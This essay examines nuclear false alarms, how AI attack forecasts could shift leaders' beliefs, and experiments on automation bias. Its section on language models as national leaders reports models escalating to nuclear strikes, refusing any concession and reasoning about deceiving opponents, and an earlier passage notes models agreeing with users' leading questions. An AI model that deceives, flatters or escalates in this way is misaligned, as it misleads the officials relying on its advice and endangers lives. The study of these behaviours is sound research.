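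A second sensor would not rule out every false alarm. Barrett points out that both satellites and radar could detect a real missile launched for some purpose other than an attack. He also imagines a Russian satellite that detects flares near American missile silos and is then destroyed by debris. Its operators would have to decide whether the flares came from a gas fire and the satellite was lost by accident, or whether they had seen an attack and the satellite had been sabotaged.

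The number of missiles helped Petrov recognize a false alarm because it was too small for a real attack, and inconsistent numbers helped the Americans do the same in June 1980. The number didn't help in November 1979, because an attack with 1,400 missiles was plausible. In 1995, an attack with one missile seemed implausible until someone thought of an explanation. An AI system that had been describing how an adversary might start a war could easily supply such explanations.

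The people judging these alarms also had little reason to expect an attack that day. This is harder to document, since officers rarely write down how likely they thought a nuclear war was. Relations were bad in 1979 and 1980 and worse in 1983, but the two sides were not in a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that at a tenser time, or if the Soviet Union had tested missiles at the same moment, American officials might have launched the bombers or done worse.

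American procedures treated international tension as evidence of an attack. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment that an attack was under way. In a crisis, intelligence could provide one indication, so a single faulty sensor could provide the second. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a positive indication, because saboteurs might have caused it.

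### When a forecast has already predicted an attack

An AI attack forecast would be a form of strategic intelligence, so under rules like these it could provide half the evidence for believing a false alarm. Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much difference that could make.

Suppose a launch alarm sounds in 99 per cent of real attacks and in 0.1 per cent of comparable periods without one, which makes it 990 times as likely in a real attack. On an ordinary day, an officer might put the chance of attack at one in a million. The alarm raises this to about one in a thousand, so the officer should look for a fault. But if a forecast has already raised the estimate to 5 per cent, the same alarm raises it to about 98 per cent. If the forecast was wrong and the chance before the alarm was still one in a million, the president would believe an attack was almost certain when the chance was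 about one in a thousand.

A forecast would have to be very strong evidence to raise anyone's estimate from one in a million to 5 per cent. The imaginary system described earlier (95 per cent detection, 1 per cent false alarms) could raise it to 5 per cent only for someone whose estimate was already about 1 in 1,800. Badly designed software could raise the estimate more easily. If an officer relied on a bot whose forecasts never went below 1 per cent, a launch alarm on a quiet day would raise the officer's estimate to 91 per cent.

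The table combines the launch alarm with that imaginary system, assuming that the two make their mistakes independently.

| Chance of attack before either | After a launch alarm alone | If the forecast had warned of attack | If the forecast had found no sign of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 9% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99% | 5% |
| 5% | 98% | over 99.9% | 72% |

The last column shows how a forecast could help. In a tense week, when the chance of attack before any alarm is 1 in 1,000, a launch alarm raises it to 50 per cent. If a good forecasting system has found no sign of preparations, the chance after the alarm is only 5 per cent, and the officer has a strong reason to tell the president that the alarm is probably false. In a serious crisis, the same forecast is still useful, but it leaves a 72 per cent chance of attack, which is far too high to dismiss.

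If an adversary could hide half its preparations, this reassurance would be weaker too, because the 5 per cent in the middle row would rise to 33 per cent.

The danger would be greatest if a forecast stayed high for some time, because ordinary false alarms would continue. At the rate of 1979 and 1980, officers would have to assess about four possible threats in a fortnight. They would resolve most of them quickly, but the chance of an alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference during that fortnight would be about one in ten.

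### Estimating the risk of inadvertent war

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how often a false alarm would lead the United States or Russia to launch. They used a fault tree, which engineers also use for nuclear power plants. It starts with the disaster and works back through the failures that could cause it. The model multiplies the probabilities of failures that must all occur, and adds the rates of separate routes that could each cause the disaster.

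For an ordinary false alarm, the yearly rate of inadvertent war is

serious false alarms per year × chance that officers refer one to the leader × chance that the leader launches

With invented numbers, two serious alarms a year, each with a 1 in 100 chance of referral and a 1 in 3 chance of launch once referred, would give about a 0.7 per cent chance of launch a year. The model makes this calculation separately for calm periods and crises, and adds the chance that one country mistakes a nuclear terrorist attack for an attack by the other.

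For crises, the model also includes minor alarms that nobody can explain in time. If officers take y minutes on average to resolve an alarm and the leader must decide within w minutes, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−w/y). For a Russia that is ready to launch on warning and faces land-based missiles, the central estimates are 3.5 minutes to resolve an alarm and 16 minutes to decide, so about 1 per cent of alarms would remain unresolved. For missiles from a nearby submarine, the decision time is practically zero, so almost every alarm would remain unresolved. This is why the model's median estimate of the yearly risk falls from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent if both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts.

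The figures for false alarms come from American records of 1977 to 1983, which show 43 to 255 missile display conferences a year and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. The most likely figure for crises is one every 50 years, based on the Cuban missile crisis, with each lasting 13 to 30 days. Some of the alarm data come from a US naval officer's thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985). Marsh found that inadvertent war was improbable if leaders waited for two kinds of sensor to agree, but significantly more likely if they were willing to launch on a warning from only one.

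The least certain number is the chance that a leader would launch, which reflects a lack of evidence more than any knowledge of presidents. Barrett and colleagues began by treating every probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which gives an average of one in two. For calm periods, they then took account of one case, in 1995, when a leader did not launch, which lowered the average to one in three. They had no cases for crises, so that average stayed at one in two.

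With them, the model gives a median risk of 0.9 per cent a year and a mean of 2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median falls to 0.3 per cent and the range is 0.001 to 5 per cent. The authors advise readers to pay more attention to the ranges and trends than to any single figure. They warn that some inputs are probably too high, but also that the model leaves out other ways a war could start.

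The model also assumes that Soviet and Russian procedures are similar enough to American ones to be treated alike. If Soviet forces would have waited for nuclear explosions before launching, as Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces maintains, the estimates are much too high for at least the Soviet years. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge the debate over whether either country would launch on warning, but they account for it only roughly, by giving a wide range to leaders' decisions.

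On the model's average inputs, the two countries would be in crisis about one day in 600, yet those days account for about half the mean risk. If a mistaken forecast kept both governments on a crisis footing for two weeks once a decade, the expected time in crisis would more than triple, and so would the risk from crises. The forecast could add this risk without persuading anyone to strike, because it would make both governments readier to believe the next false alarm from a faulty chip.

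### Would machine learning have prevented these alarms?

Agahi notes that technical failures caused several false alarms, which raises the question of whether the missile-recognition software she describes would have stopped these four.

Petrov's false alarm is the strongest argument for such software. A model trained on enough examples of sunlight reflecting from clouds could have recognised the pattern. But the Soviet satellite system was new and might not have recorded many examples, and its designers were already proud that computers rather than people made the assessment. A better algorithm would have helped, though someone would still have had to doubt its output when the data were unfamiliar.

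In 1979 the same software might have made things worse. The simulated data were supposed to look like a Soviet attack, so a good classifier would probably have declared them genuine with high confidence. Operators needed to know where the data had come from, and the remedy was to move testing to another building. In June 1980 the sensors had correctly detected nothing, so there was no false missile track to filter out. A simple rule that compared NORAD's messages with the sensor data could have caught the error at once, without a classifier.

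The Norwegian alarm came from a real rocket. Machine learning might have matched its flight to a known research model, or detected sooner that it was heading away from Russia. It could not have revealed what Norway intended, but Norway's advance notice would have done so if someone had passed it on.

So machine learning would have had a good chance of preventing one of the four alarms and might have shortened another. It could also help with the hundreds of lesser detections that officers assess each year. Software that gets more information out of the same signal can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Marsh thought that reducing false alarms inevitably meant missing more real attacks, which is true if officers only change how much evidence they require. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, note the argument that more accurate detection would give leaders more time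 to consider a response, and the opposing fear that automated systems would escalate a crisis before people could intervene.

In the model by Barrett and colleagues, cutting the number of false alarms reduces the risk of war by a smaller proportion. This is mostly a result of their statistical method, which treats each alarm that officers resolve as evidence that they will resolve the next one. But real crews also learn from false alarms, and those who see one every few years may be less likely to doubt it than crews who see two a week.

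They would also have better reason to believe an alarm. If a filter removed nine out of ten false launch alarms without missing any real ones, an alarm would be 9,900 times as likely in an attack as otherwise. A president who had put the chance of attack at 5 per cent because of a forecast would then raise it to 99.8 per cent after an alarm, compared with 98 per cent without the filter. That would be correct if the 5 per cent was sound. If it was not, the filter would still make a mistaken launch less likely overall, but it would not correct the forecast.

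## How people and language models respond to warnings in experiments

When Barrett and colleagues estimated the risk of inadvertent war, they had to guess how often a leader would believe an alarm. Researchers cannot put a president through a real warning of nuclear attack, so they have given machine advice to members of the public, military cadets and policy professionals, and have had language models play national leaders. None of these experiments measured how many people struck first after receiving an AI forecast of nuclear attack, so the evidence on that question is indirect.

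### Trusting a machine too much or too little

In 2003 the Patriot air-defence system was involved in two accidents that killed three people, partly because its software failed to recognise friendly aircraft. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) recounts the case and adds that military practice at the time favoured the automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite mistake in 1988, when the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

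People may trust an automated forecast too much, which psychologists call automation bias, or too little, which they call algorithm aversion. Either mistake could lead to a nuclear first strike, if leaders believe a false alarm or dismiss a reassuring forecast.

### Experience and training

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, people did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds a human analyst or an AI then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and people could change their answer.

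They did so in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a modest amount, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

The pattern is plausible, but the differences are modest, and the figure for the most knowledgeable people is uncertain because only 25 people answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer on advice was also often sensible, because people identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five in practice, barely better than guessing.

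In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had been to university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, about 8 per cent of cadets followed the AI when it was wrong, compared with 18 per cent of civilians. These figures allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

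Military training may explain the gap, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but so may other differences between the groups. The civilians took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to far more people. The cadets were volunteers, fewer than half of those invited, and they were much better at recognising aircraft to begin with.

The same study's apparent finding that people distrust AI far more often than they trust it too much is probably misleading. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45 per cent. However, the civilians had about 1,580 easy rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 1,592, so it apparently includes rounds in which the AI agreed with an answer that was already right. People who kept that answer would have counted as rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence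 in one's first answer.

They also cite a review of earlier research, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This is worrying for attack forecasts because a system that reported "no attack" every week would nearly always be right, and its users would have years to get used to accepting its output.

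### Stated confidence and prior beliefs

The experimenters described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still being tested. In the nine-country survey, describing the AI as extensively tested raised the chance that people would change their answer after its advice by less than two percentage points. The description made little difference to people who distrusted AI in general. The cadets reacted more strongly, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. The matched civilians hardly reacted.

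The cadets' response was reasonable if the description was true. But nobody can test a forecast of nuclear attack against past cases, so a supplier's claim of extensive testing could mislead a well-trained officer more than a civilian who ignored it. The experiments are also weak evidence about how people respond to numerical scores. An officer who sees "90 per cent" beside an alert may react quite differently from one who has read a sentence about testing.

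People's confidence in their own judgment also affected how often they changed their answers after AI advice. Those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answer 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got them all wrong. By analogy, a president who is sure that an attack is coming might be hard to reassure.

A forecast that confirms a president's fear may be more dangerous than one that contradicts it. The aircraft experiments could not measure this effect because they did not record whether people became more certain when the AI agreed with their first answer. A president who puts the chance of attack at 35 per cent, and would strike at 40, needs to become only slightly more certain to order a strike. Language models tend to agree with their users, so an adviser who asked a leading question might get the expected answer and then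 report it to the president as independent confirmation.

### Deciding with and without a deadline

In the aircraft experiment, people relied more on advice in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from an AI. Time pressure was only part of what made those rounds harder.

A virtual-reality simulation called *The Nuclear Biscuit* comes much closer to a president's situation. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, its designers, Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt, tested it in late 2021 on Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. The participant plays the US president when early-warning systems report incoming missiles. The participant has 15 minutes to choose a response, and the retaliatory strikes on offer would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*.

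In an interview quoted by the website Virtual Uncle, Kütt told the Guardian that most people "picked an escalatory option" and very few chose not to respond. Weiner said people wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. In a seminar announcement, the researchers said their experiment and two controlled observations cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally in such a situation.

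"Most" and "very few" are too vague to compare with results from the other experiments, and the deadline may not have been the only cause. If an officer hands the president a list of strikes, doing nothing can feel like failing to choose. Weiner, Kütt and three colleagues have since studied how the set of options affects the decision, and *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* (Slovic, 2026) lists their work as a manuscript. Other researchers can look for effects of the deadline and the options in the transcripts that Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited as *Nuclear Biscuit*. The participants had no AI adviser and were responding to a reported launch, so the simulation is better evidence about launch on warning than about forecasts.

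Players in the Carnegie Endowment's Taiwan game behaved differently, taking time to question the AI's reasoning. The game simulated a Chinese blockade (Chivvis, 2024, *Is AI the Future of National Security?*). In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) used the scenario to examine how AI would affect the speed of decisions, leaders' perceptions and groupthink.

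A blockade unfolds over days or weeks, so the players had time to ask questions. People may well examine a warning when they have time and act on it when they do not, but comparing these two games is not enough to show this, because they also differed in their weapons, their players and whether an AI was present.

In a third game, the *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, players decided how much to rely on a new AI tool and how best to use it as a crisis over Taiwan grew worse. Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas ran the game from August 2023 to November 2024 with people from government, the armed forces, industry and universities. The game is more realistic than a test with a single adviser and two possible answers, because real officials would also have to choose when to consult the software and what to ask it.

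### Can volunteers stand in for presidents?

Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the public partly by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that ordinary people should do the task in much the same way. This argument is fair for a radar operator but weak for a president. Even junior personnel may differ from the public, since the results from West Point suggest that civilians make about twice as many errors of over-trust.

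Politicians can differ from the public too. In their experiments on automated nuclear threats, Schwartz and Horowitz found that members of the British public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but members of Parliament did not. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* that the biases that affect what people buy in a supermarket may also affect leaders' decisions about nuclear weapons.

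Leaders are prone to bias too, but the size of an effect in students is a poor estimate of its size in a president, who is usually decades older and has many advisers. The stakes also differ, since survey participants lose nothing if they misidentify an aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn note earlier research in which people grew warier of algorithms as decisions became more important. Petrov doubted his computer when the stakes were extremely high, which fits that pattern, but his is only one case.

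### Language models as nuclear-armed leaders

A language model might write the assessment that a president reads, so it matters how these models reason about an adversary. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

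On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast what its opponent would do. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each action but hid the scores from the models. Surrender scored −95, all-out conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike 450 and nuclear attacks on cities 1,000. Both sides moved at once, and nuclear-level actions sometimes escalated further by accident.

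In 95 per cent of games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its less extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

| Model | Games in which it reached 450 or more | Forecasts within 50 points | Average error in forecasts |
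|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 66% | expected 6 points too much escalation |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 51% | expected 55 points too much |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 59% | expected 43 points too little |

The 95 per cent figure may somewhat overstate the share of games with actual nuclear use, because two of the actions that score above 450 are threats to attack cities, not attacks. Payne mentions three occasions on which a model made such a threat although nobody had used a nuclear weapon. The rules also encouraged escalation. Unlike in a real conflict, the side that escalated further on a turn automatically gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won.

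The forecasts were less accurate than they look, because all the conventional actions fall in a narrow range, from 3 to 100 points. A model that predicted limited sanctions (20 points) and instead faced a ground advance with sustained bombardment (70 points) would still have been within 50 points, but a president would not consider that a good forecast.

GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effects. Still, an attack forecast also sets a deadline, so a government that found a model cautious in tests with open-ended crises could get quite different advice after telling it that an attack was likely within 48 hours.

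### Did the models pre-empt one another?

One of Payne's scenarios resembles an attack forecast. He told both models that intelligence agencies had high confidence that the other side was preparing a massive nuclear strike, perhaps within hours. He also told them that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. In Ellsberg's terms, Payne set a high probability of attack and a low strike threshold, so striking was the answer his instructions called for.

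Gemini gave that answer on the fourth turn of a game against GPT-5.2. It noted that GPT-5.2 had issued a final nuclear warning three turns in a row, interpreted the warnings as cover for the last preparations, and chose all-out war. By Gemini's account, GPT-5.2 was already using nuclear weapons, so this was not strictly a first strike, but it was meant to prevent a larger attack that Gemini had predicted.

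Claude's behaviour is more informative because it went against the instructions. It first returned its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Payne had described the intelligence elsewhere in Claude's briefing as only moderately reliable, "with significant gaps", and Claude reasoned that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent. Its opponent, Gemini, then de-escalated too. Claude later escalated gradually and won.

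In another game of this scenario, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide a real attack, but forecast only another threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, but an accident turned it into an attack, and the turn ended in all-out nuclear war. Payne treats Gemini's forecast as a serious failure. The forecast did understate how extreme the threat would be, but no forecast of an adversary's intentions could have foreseen the accident.

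### Simulations in which escalation stayed limited

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that Payne's abstract games offer little insight into real escalation. He ran hundreds of simulations of more specific conflicts, including a US-China war over Taiwan in 2030. He gave a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and made it explicitly weigh escalation against restraint.

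Nuclear weapons tended to be used when one side was about to lose the conventional war in the region, not when its survival was at stake. Their use was usually limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or bargaining after severe damage. Keay reached similar conclusions in exercises with people. That agreement is encouraging, but it isn't independent confirmation because he had given the model lessons from human wargames. He also gives no percentages to compare with Payne's.

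The two sets of results conflict less than their headlines do. In both, models would use nuclear weapons but usually stopped short of all-out war. Neither set measures how often a model would try to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces to pre-empt an expected attack, since a limited strike on an advancing army has a different purpose.

How researchers set up a simulation can change the outcome even if the crisis stays the same. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts in a game about a conflict between the United States and China. The models' choices were more or less aggressive depending on whether the models simulated a discussion among the players or directly stated what a team would do. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds. They are long out of date, but GPT-5.2's response to deadlines suggests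 that newer models can be sensitive to framing too.

### From a model that plays to a model that advises

Singer (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that studies like Payne's address the wrong danger. He says that no political leader would let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and that no leader would follow its advice on a launch against their own judgment. He worries more about errors in military AI and about overconfident people who do not understand it.

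Singer is probably right that leaders will keep the decision for themselves. But a president can reject every recommendation from an AI and still rely on its estimate of what the enemy is doing, particularly if the estimate arrives in an ordinary intelligence briefing. Payne's results on forecasting are therefore more relevant than his count of nuclear strikes. Gemini and GPT-5.2 erred in opposite directions on average, so they might give a president quite different impressions of the same adversary. Newer models have replaced all three models Payne tested, so a government would have to measure the errors of whichever one it used.

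The models refused to make concessions, so one that drafted a president's options might also leave concessions out, and a hurried president might not notice. It might still include them if officials asked for a full range of options.

### Could AI make leaders more restrained?

The international relations scholars Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argue that AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis understand their adversary. A frightened president may see an enemy's dispersed missiles only as a threat. Holmes and Wheeler think an AI system's "detached and unemotional analysis" could help the president see the crisis from the other side and find ways to de-escalate.

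Payne's games provide some support for this. In the first-strike scenario, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and it de-escalated. In a game against itself, however, it identified a dangerous spiral and then launched several nuclear strikes, reasoning that backing down would encourage other rivals. The models also used their understanding of opponents to deceive them. One reasoned that its opponent might read a signal as weakness, "which we can exploit".

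A model that can identify an adversary's fear will therefore not necessarily recommend restraint, especially if its task is to win. Holmes and Wheeler have in mind a different task, in which officials ask a model how dispersing their bombers would look to the adversary, and what the adversary would probably do if it were only afraid. Games between language models cannot show whether the answer would calm a president, because that depends on how people react. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of officials the same attack forecast in a crisis game, telling only one group the adversary's likely point of view, and comparing how many in each group chose to strike.

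## What leaders can do with early warning short of striking

The officials in such an experiment would need more options than striking or waiting. A president who gets a forecast two days ahead can ask for more evidence, telephone the adversary, publish the warning, move people and weapons out of danger, raise the alert level or do nothing. Ellsberg's formula treats all these as waiting, but they have very different effects on the chance of an attack and the damage it would do.

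### Finding out more and making contact

Asking for more intelligence leaves a country's forces as vulnerable as before, so the main drawback is the delay. The adversary will probably not notice a satellite collecting it, but is more likely to notice an aircraft. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy that his forces could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber.

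More pictures of the same bases may not help much. In SPIE's *Satellite warriors*, Jeffrey Lewis, who studies satellite images of nuclear sites, says "We don't ever see a nuclear weapon or missile", so analysts infer activity from buildings and breaks in routine. They would learn more by checking for a step that an attacker could not skip. For example, analysts believe that India and Pakistan store their warheads apart from their missiles, so a convoy leaving a warhead store would be a much stronger warning sign than a busy car park. American and Russian silo missiles already carry their warheads, so this check would not work for them.

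After studying the 1983 war scare, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board recommended that analysts write out each major explanation of the evidence and weigh it by the probability that it is right and by the harm to the United States if officials wrongly reject it. Wrongly rejecting the explanation that an adversary is about to strike would be terrible, but wrongly rejecting the explanation that it is afraid of the United States could also start a war, so analysts should list both when they assess an attack forecast.

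A telephone call does not protect any weapons, and it tells a real attacker that the plan is no longer secret, which might make the attacker give up or hurry. But if neither side is planning an attack, a call can do a lot of good. In February 2019, a senior Indian official woke Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, to say that Pakistan had begun preparing nuclear weapons for a strike and that India was considering its own escalation. Pompeo asked him "to do nothing and give us a minute", according to Gulf Today's *Pompeo says US averted nuclear war between India Pakistan* (2023). Pakistan's army chief denied that Pakistan was preparing a strike and, Pompeo thought, believed that India was. American diplomats needed a few hours to convince each side that the other was not, RNZ (2023) reported.

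If Pompeo's account is right, two governments had made the same false forecast about each other without AI. Neither had commented when RNZ published its report. *The Pulwama Crisis*, from the Arms Control Association, however, describes the press reports of unusual movements at nuclear sites in such crises as unsubstantiated, and the nuclear signals as aimed largely at frightening other countries into intervening. The Indian official's call may have had the same purpose. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) examines five South Asian nuclear crises in which the United States mediated. In a crisis of their own, Washington and Moscow would have no mediator with similar influence.

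### Moving leaders and weapons

Moving leaders to shelter makes it harder for an enemy to kill everyone who can order retaliation. In October 1962 senior American officials got pink cards that entitled them to helicopter seats, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Kennedy's press secretary, Pierre Salinger, received an envelope with instructions for leaving the city, which his wife was to open if he went into hiding. An evacuation is very alarming to an adversary, because leaders planning an attack would also want to be underground before the retaliation arrived. A government can get much of the benefit by sending a few designated successors away and keeping the president in public view.

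Spreading bombers over more airfields forces an enemy to use more warheads. Keeping the bombers in the air protects them better but is dangerous. The United States kept armed bombers airborne around the clock from 1961 to 1968, and stopped after several accidents, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016). In the last of these, a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed in Greenland, and the conventional explosives in the bombs scattered plutonium around the wreck.

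Mobile missiles become harder to hit once they leave their garages. Submarines gain the most from moving, but an adversary that sees them leave port cannot tell whether they are heading for a distant hiding place or for its own coast, where their missiles could strike with very little warning.

Many of these weapons can also carry conventional warheads. The physicist James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2020), thought that misjudging what a weapon carries was probably more dangerous before launch than after. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, he imagines China sending out conventionally armed DF-26 missiles during a war with the United States. American analysts could easily mistake them for nuclear ones. A forecasting system would have the same difficulty, because the launchers look alike.

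### Why dispersal can calm a crisis or inflame it

Dispersing bombers and missiles reduces a leader's need to pre-empt. A leader who values peace at 0, striking first at −40 and suffering a first strike at −100 would strike if the probability of an enemy attack exceeded 40 per cent (40 ÷ 100). If dispersal reduces the loss from an enemy first strike to 70, that threshold rises to 57 per cent (40 ÷ 70). The enemy also has less to gain from attacking.

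But dispersal may convince the enemy that an attack is coming. Suppose the chance of an enemy attack is 5 per cent. The average loss from waiting is 5 without dispersal and 3.5 with it, if dispersal doesn't change the chance of attack. If dispersal frightens the enemy enough to raise that chance above about 7 per cent, leaving the bombers in place would have been better. If the chance starts at 30 per cent, the limit is about 43 per cent. On these numbers, dispersal is worthwhile unless it multiplies the chance of attack by more than about 1.4.

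Regular drills can make dispersal less frightening. Suppose Blue would disperse its bombers in 95 per cent of the weeks before a real attack, but does so in only 1 per cent of ordinary weeks. If Red initially puts the chance that Blue is about to attack at 5 per cent, seeing the bombers disperse should raise its estimate to 83 per cent. If Blue practises dispersal in a quarter of ordinary weeks, the estimate should rise only to about 17 per cent. But Blue could use a familiar drill to hide a real attack, and Red knows this.

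Governments can also make harmless movements easier to recognise. According to War on the Rocks, the START I treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to make nuclear and conventional versions of certain weapons distinguishable. Bombers, for example, might differ visibly in what they can carry. If Blue disperses bombers that clearly have no nuclear weapons on board, it protects the aircraft and gives Red some evidence that they are not about to attack. However, Blue would need time to arm them later.

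### Raising the alert level or leaving it alone

A general alert combines many of these steps. Crews report for duty, technicians arm bombers and commanders test their communications. An alert helps bombers and mobile missiles most, because they need time to move, and silo missiles least. According to the National Security Archive, 99.5 per cent of land-based missiles were on high alert during the American alert of October 1973, but nearly all of them are ready in peacetime too.

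Past alerts were often meant as messages. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) found that American leaders put forces on alert "almost routinely" in Cold War crises, to deter opponents or support diplomacy. The Pentagon created its DEFCON scale of readiness in 1959. A year later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, the defence secretary raised the alert level from 4 to 3 after a summit with the Soviet Union collapsed, and called the move "prudent". Sagan and Suri's *The Madman Nuclear Alert* describes how President Nixon ordered a nuclear alert in October 1969 to show Moscow and Hanoi how far he would go to end the Vietnam War.

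The Soviet Union threatened China with nuclear weapons the same year. George Perkovich, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), thinks the Soviet alert was more diplomatic pressure than preparation for an attack. He also points out that even perfect intelligence could not reveal leaders' intentions if they have not yet decided what to do.

None of these alerts led to a nuclear attack, so software trained on them should treat an alert as weak evidence that an attack is coming. But a leader who uses an alert as a threat wants it to look serious, and a purely precautionary alert will look much the same.

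Doing nothing gives the other side no military move to misread, but it leaves the country as vulnerable as before. On 27 February 2022, three days after invading Ukraine, President Putin announced a "special mode of combat duty" for Russia's nuclear forces. The United States did not raise its own alert level, and it postponed a Minuteman III missile test so that Russia would not misread it. American officers also held back during the 1983 NATO exercise Able Archer 83, with much less information. The United States could accept the risk of restraint in 2022 because it had submarines at sea, which are hard to destroy in a first strike. The risk would be much greater for a country that could lose most of its weapons in such a strike.

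### One forecast, two responses

Suppose Blue's system puts the chance of a Red attack within 72 hours at 30 per cent because four of Red's submarines have left port. Red moved them to avoid a storm. Red's system puts the chance of a Blue attack at 5 per cent.

| Hours after forecast | Blue takes quiet steps | Blue orders a general alert |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The president asks for images of Red's warhead stores and sends one successor out of the capital. | The president puts all nuclear forces on alert and moves to a bunker. |
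| 6 | The president calls Red's leader, asks about the submarines and announces that ten unarmed bombers will move. | Red's system detects armed bombers at a dozen bases. Its estimate rises to 40 per cent. |
| 12 | The bombers move. Red's estimate rises to 8 per cent, and its leader does nothing. | Red disperses its mobile missiles and sends its other submarines to sea. |
| 24 | The images show no activity at the stores. Blue's estimate falls to 8 per cent. | Blue's estimate rises to 60 per cent. A general recommends a strike. |
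| 48 | The submarines return after the storm, and the bombers fly home. | The leaders finally speak, and each asks the other to stand down first. |

Suppose that by then analysts would see activity at Red's warhead stores in 80 per cent of cases where Red is preparing to attack and in 5 per cent of cases where it is not. If they see none, the probability that Red is preparing to attack falls from 30 per cent to about 8 per cent. This assumes that Red needs to move warheads before it attacks.

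The quiet steps work well here partly because Red isn't planning to attack. If it were, its leader would learn from the call that Blue was suspicious while most of Blue's bombers were still on their usual runways. Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm if Blue did nothing, 85 after the quiet steps and 70 after a general alert. If the chance of attack after the quiet steps is 20 per cent, the general alert is better only if it keeps that chance below about 24 per cent. A country with many submarines already at sea gains less from the alert, so it has a stronger case for starting with the quiet steps.

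The quiet steps are also easier to undo. Blue can bring ten bombers home without asking Red for anything. But after a general alert, whichever side stands down first makes itself vulnerable while the other is still ready to fire.

### The American warnings about Ukraine

Publishing a warning can spoil a surprise and help allies prepare, though it does not protect any weapons. The United States tried this before Russia invaded Ukraine. In November 2021 President Biden sent the CIA director, William Burns, to Moscow to say that Washington knew about the planning and to warn of the consequences. In December officials released an assessment that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. Early in 2022 they disclosed alleged Russian plans to stage a pretext, including a fake video. On 18 February Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade, and Russia invaded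 six days later.

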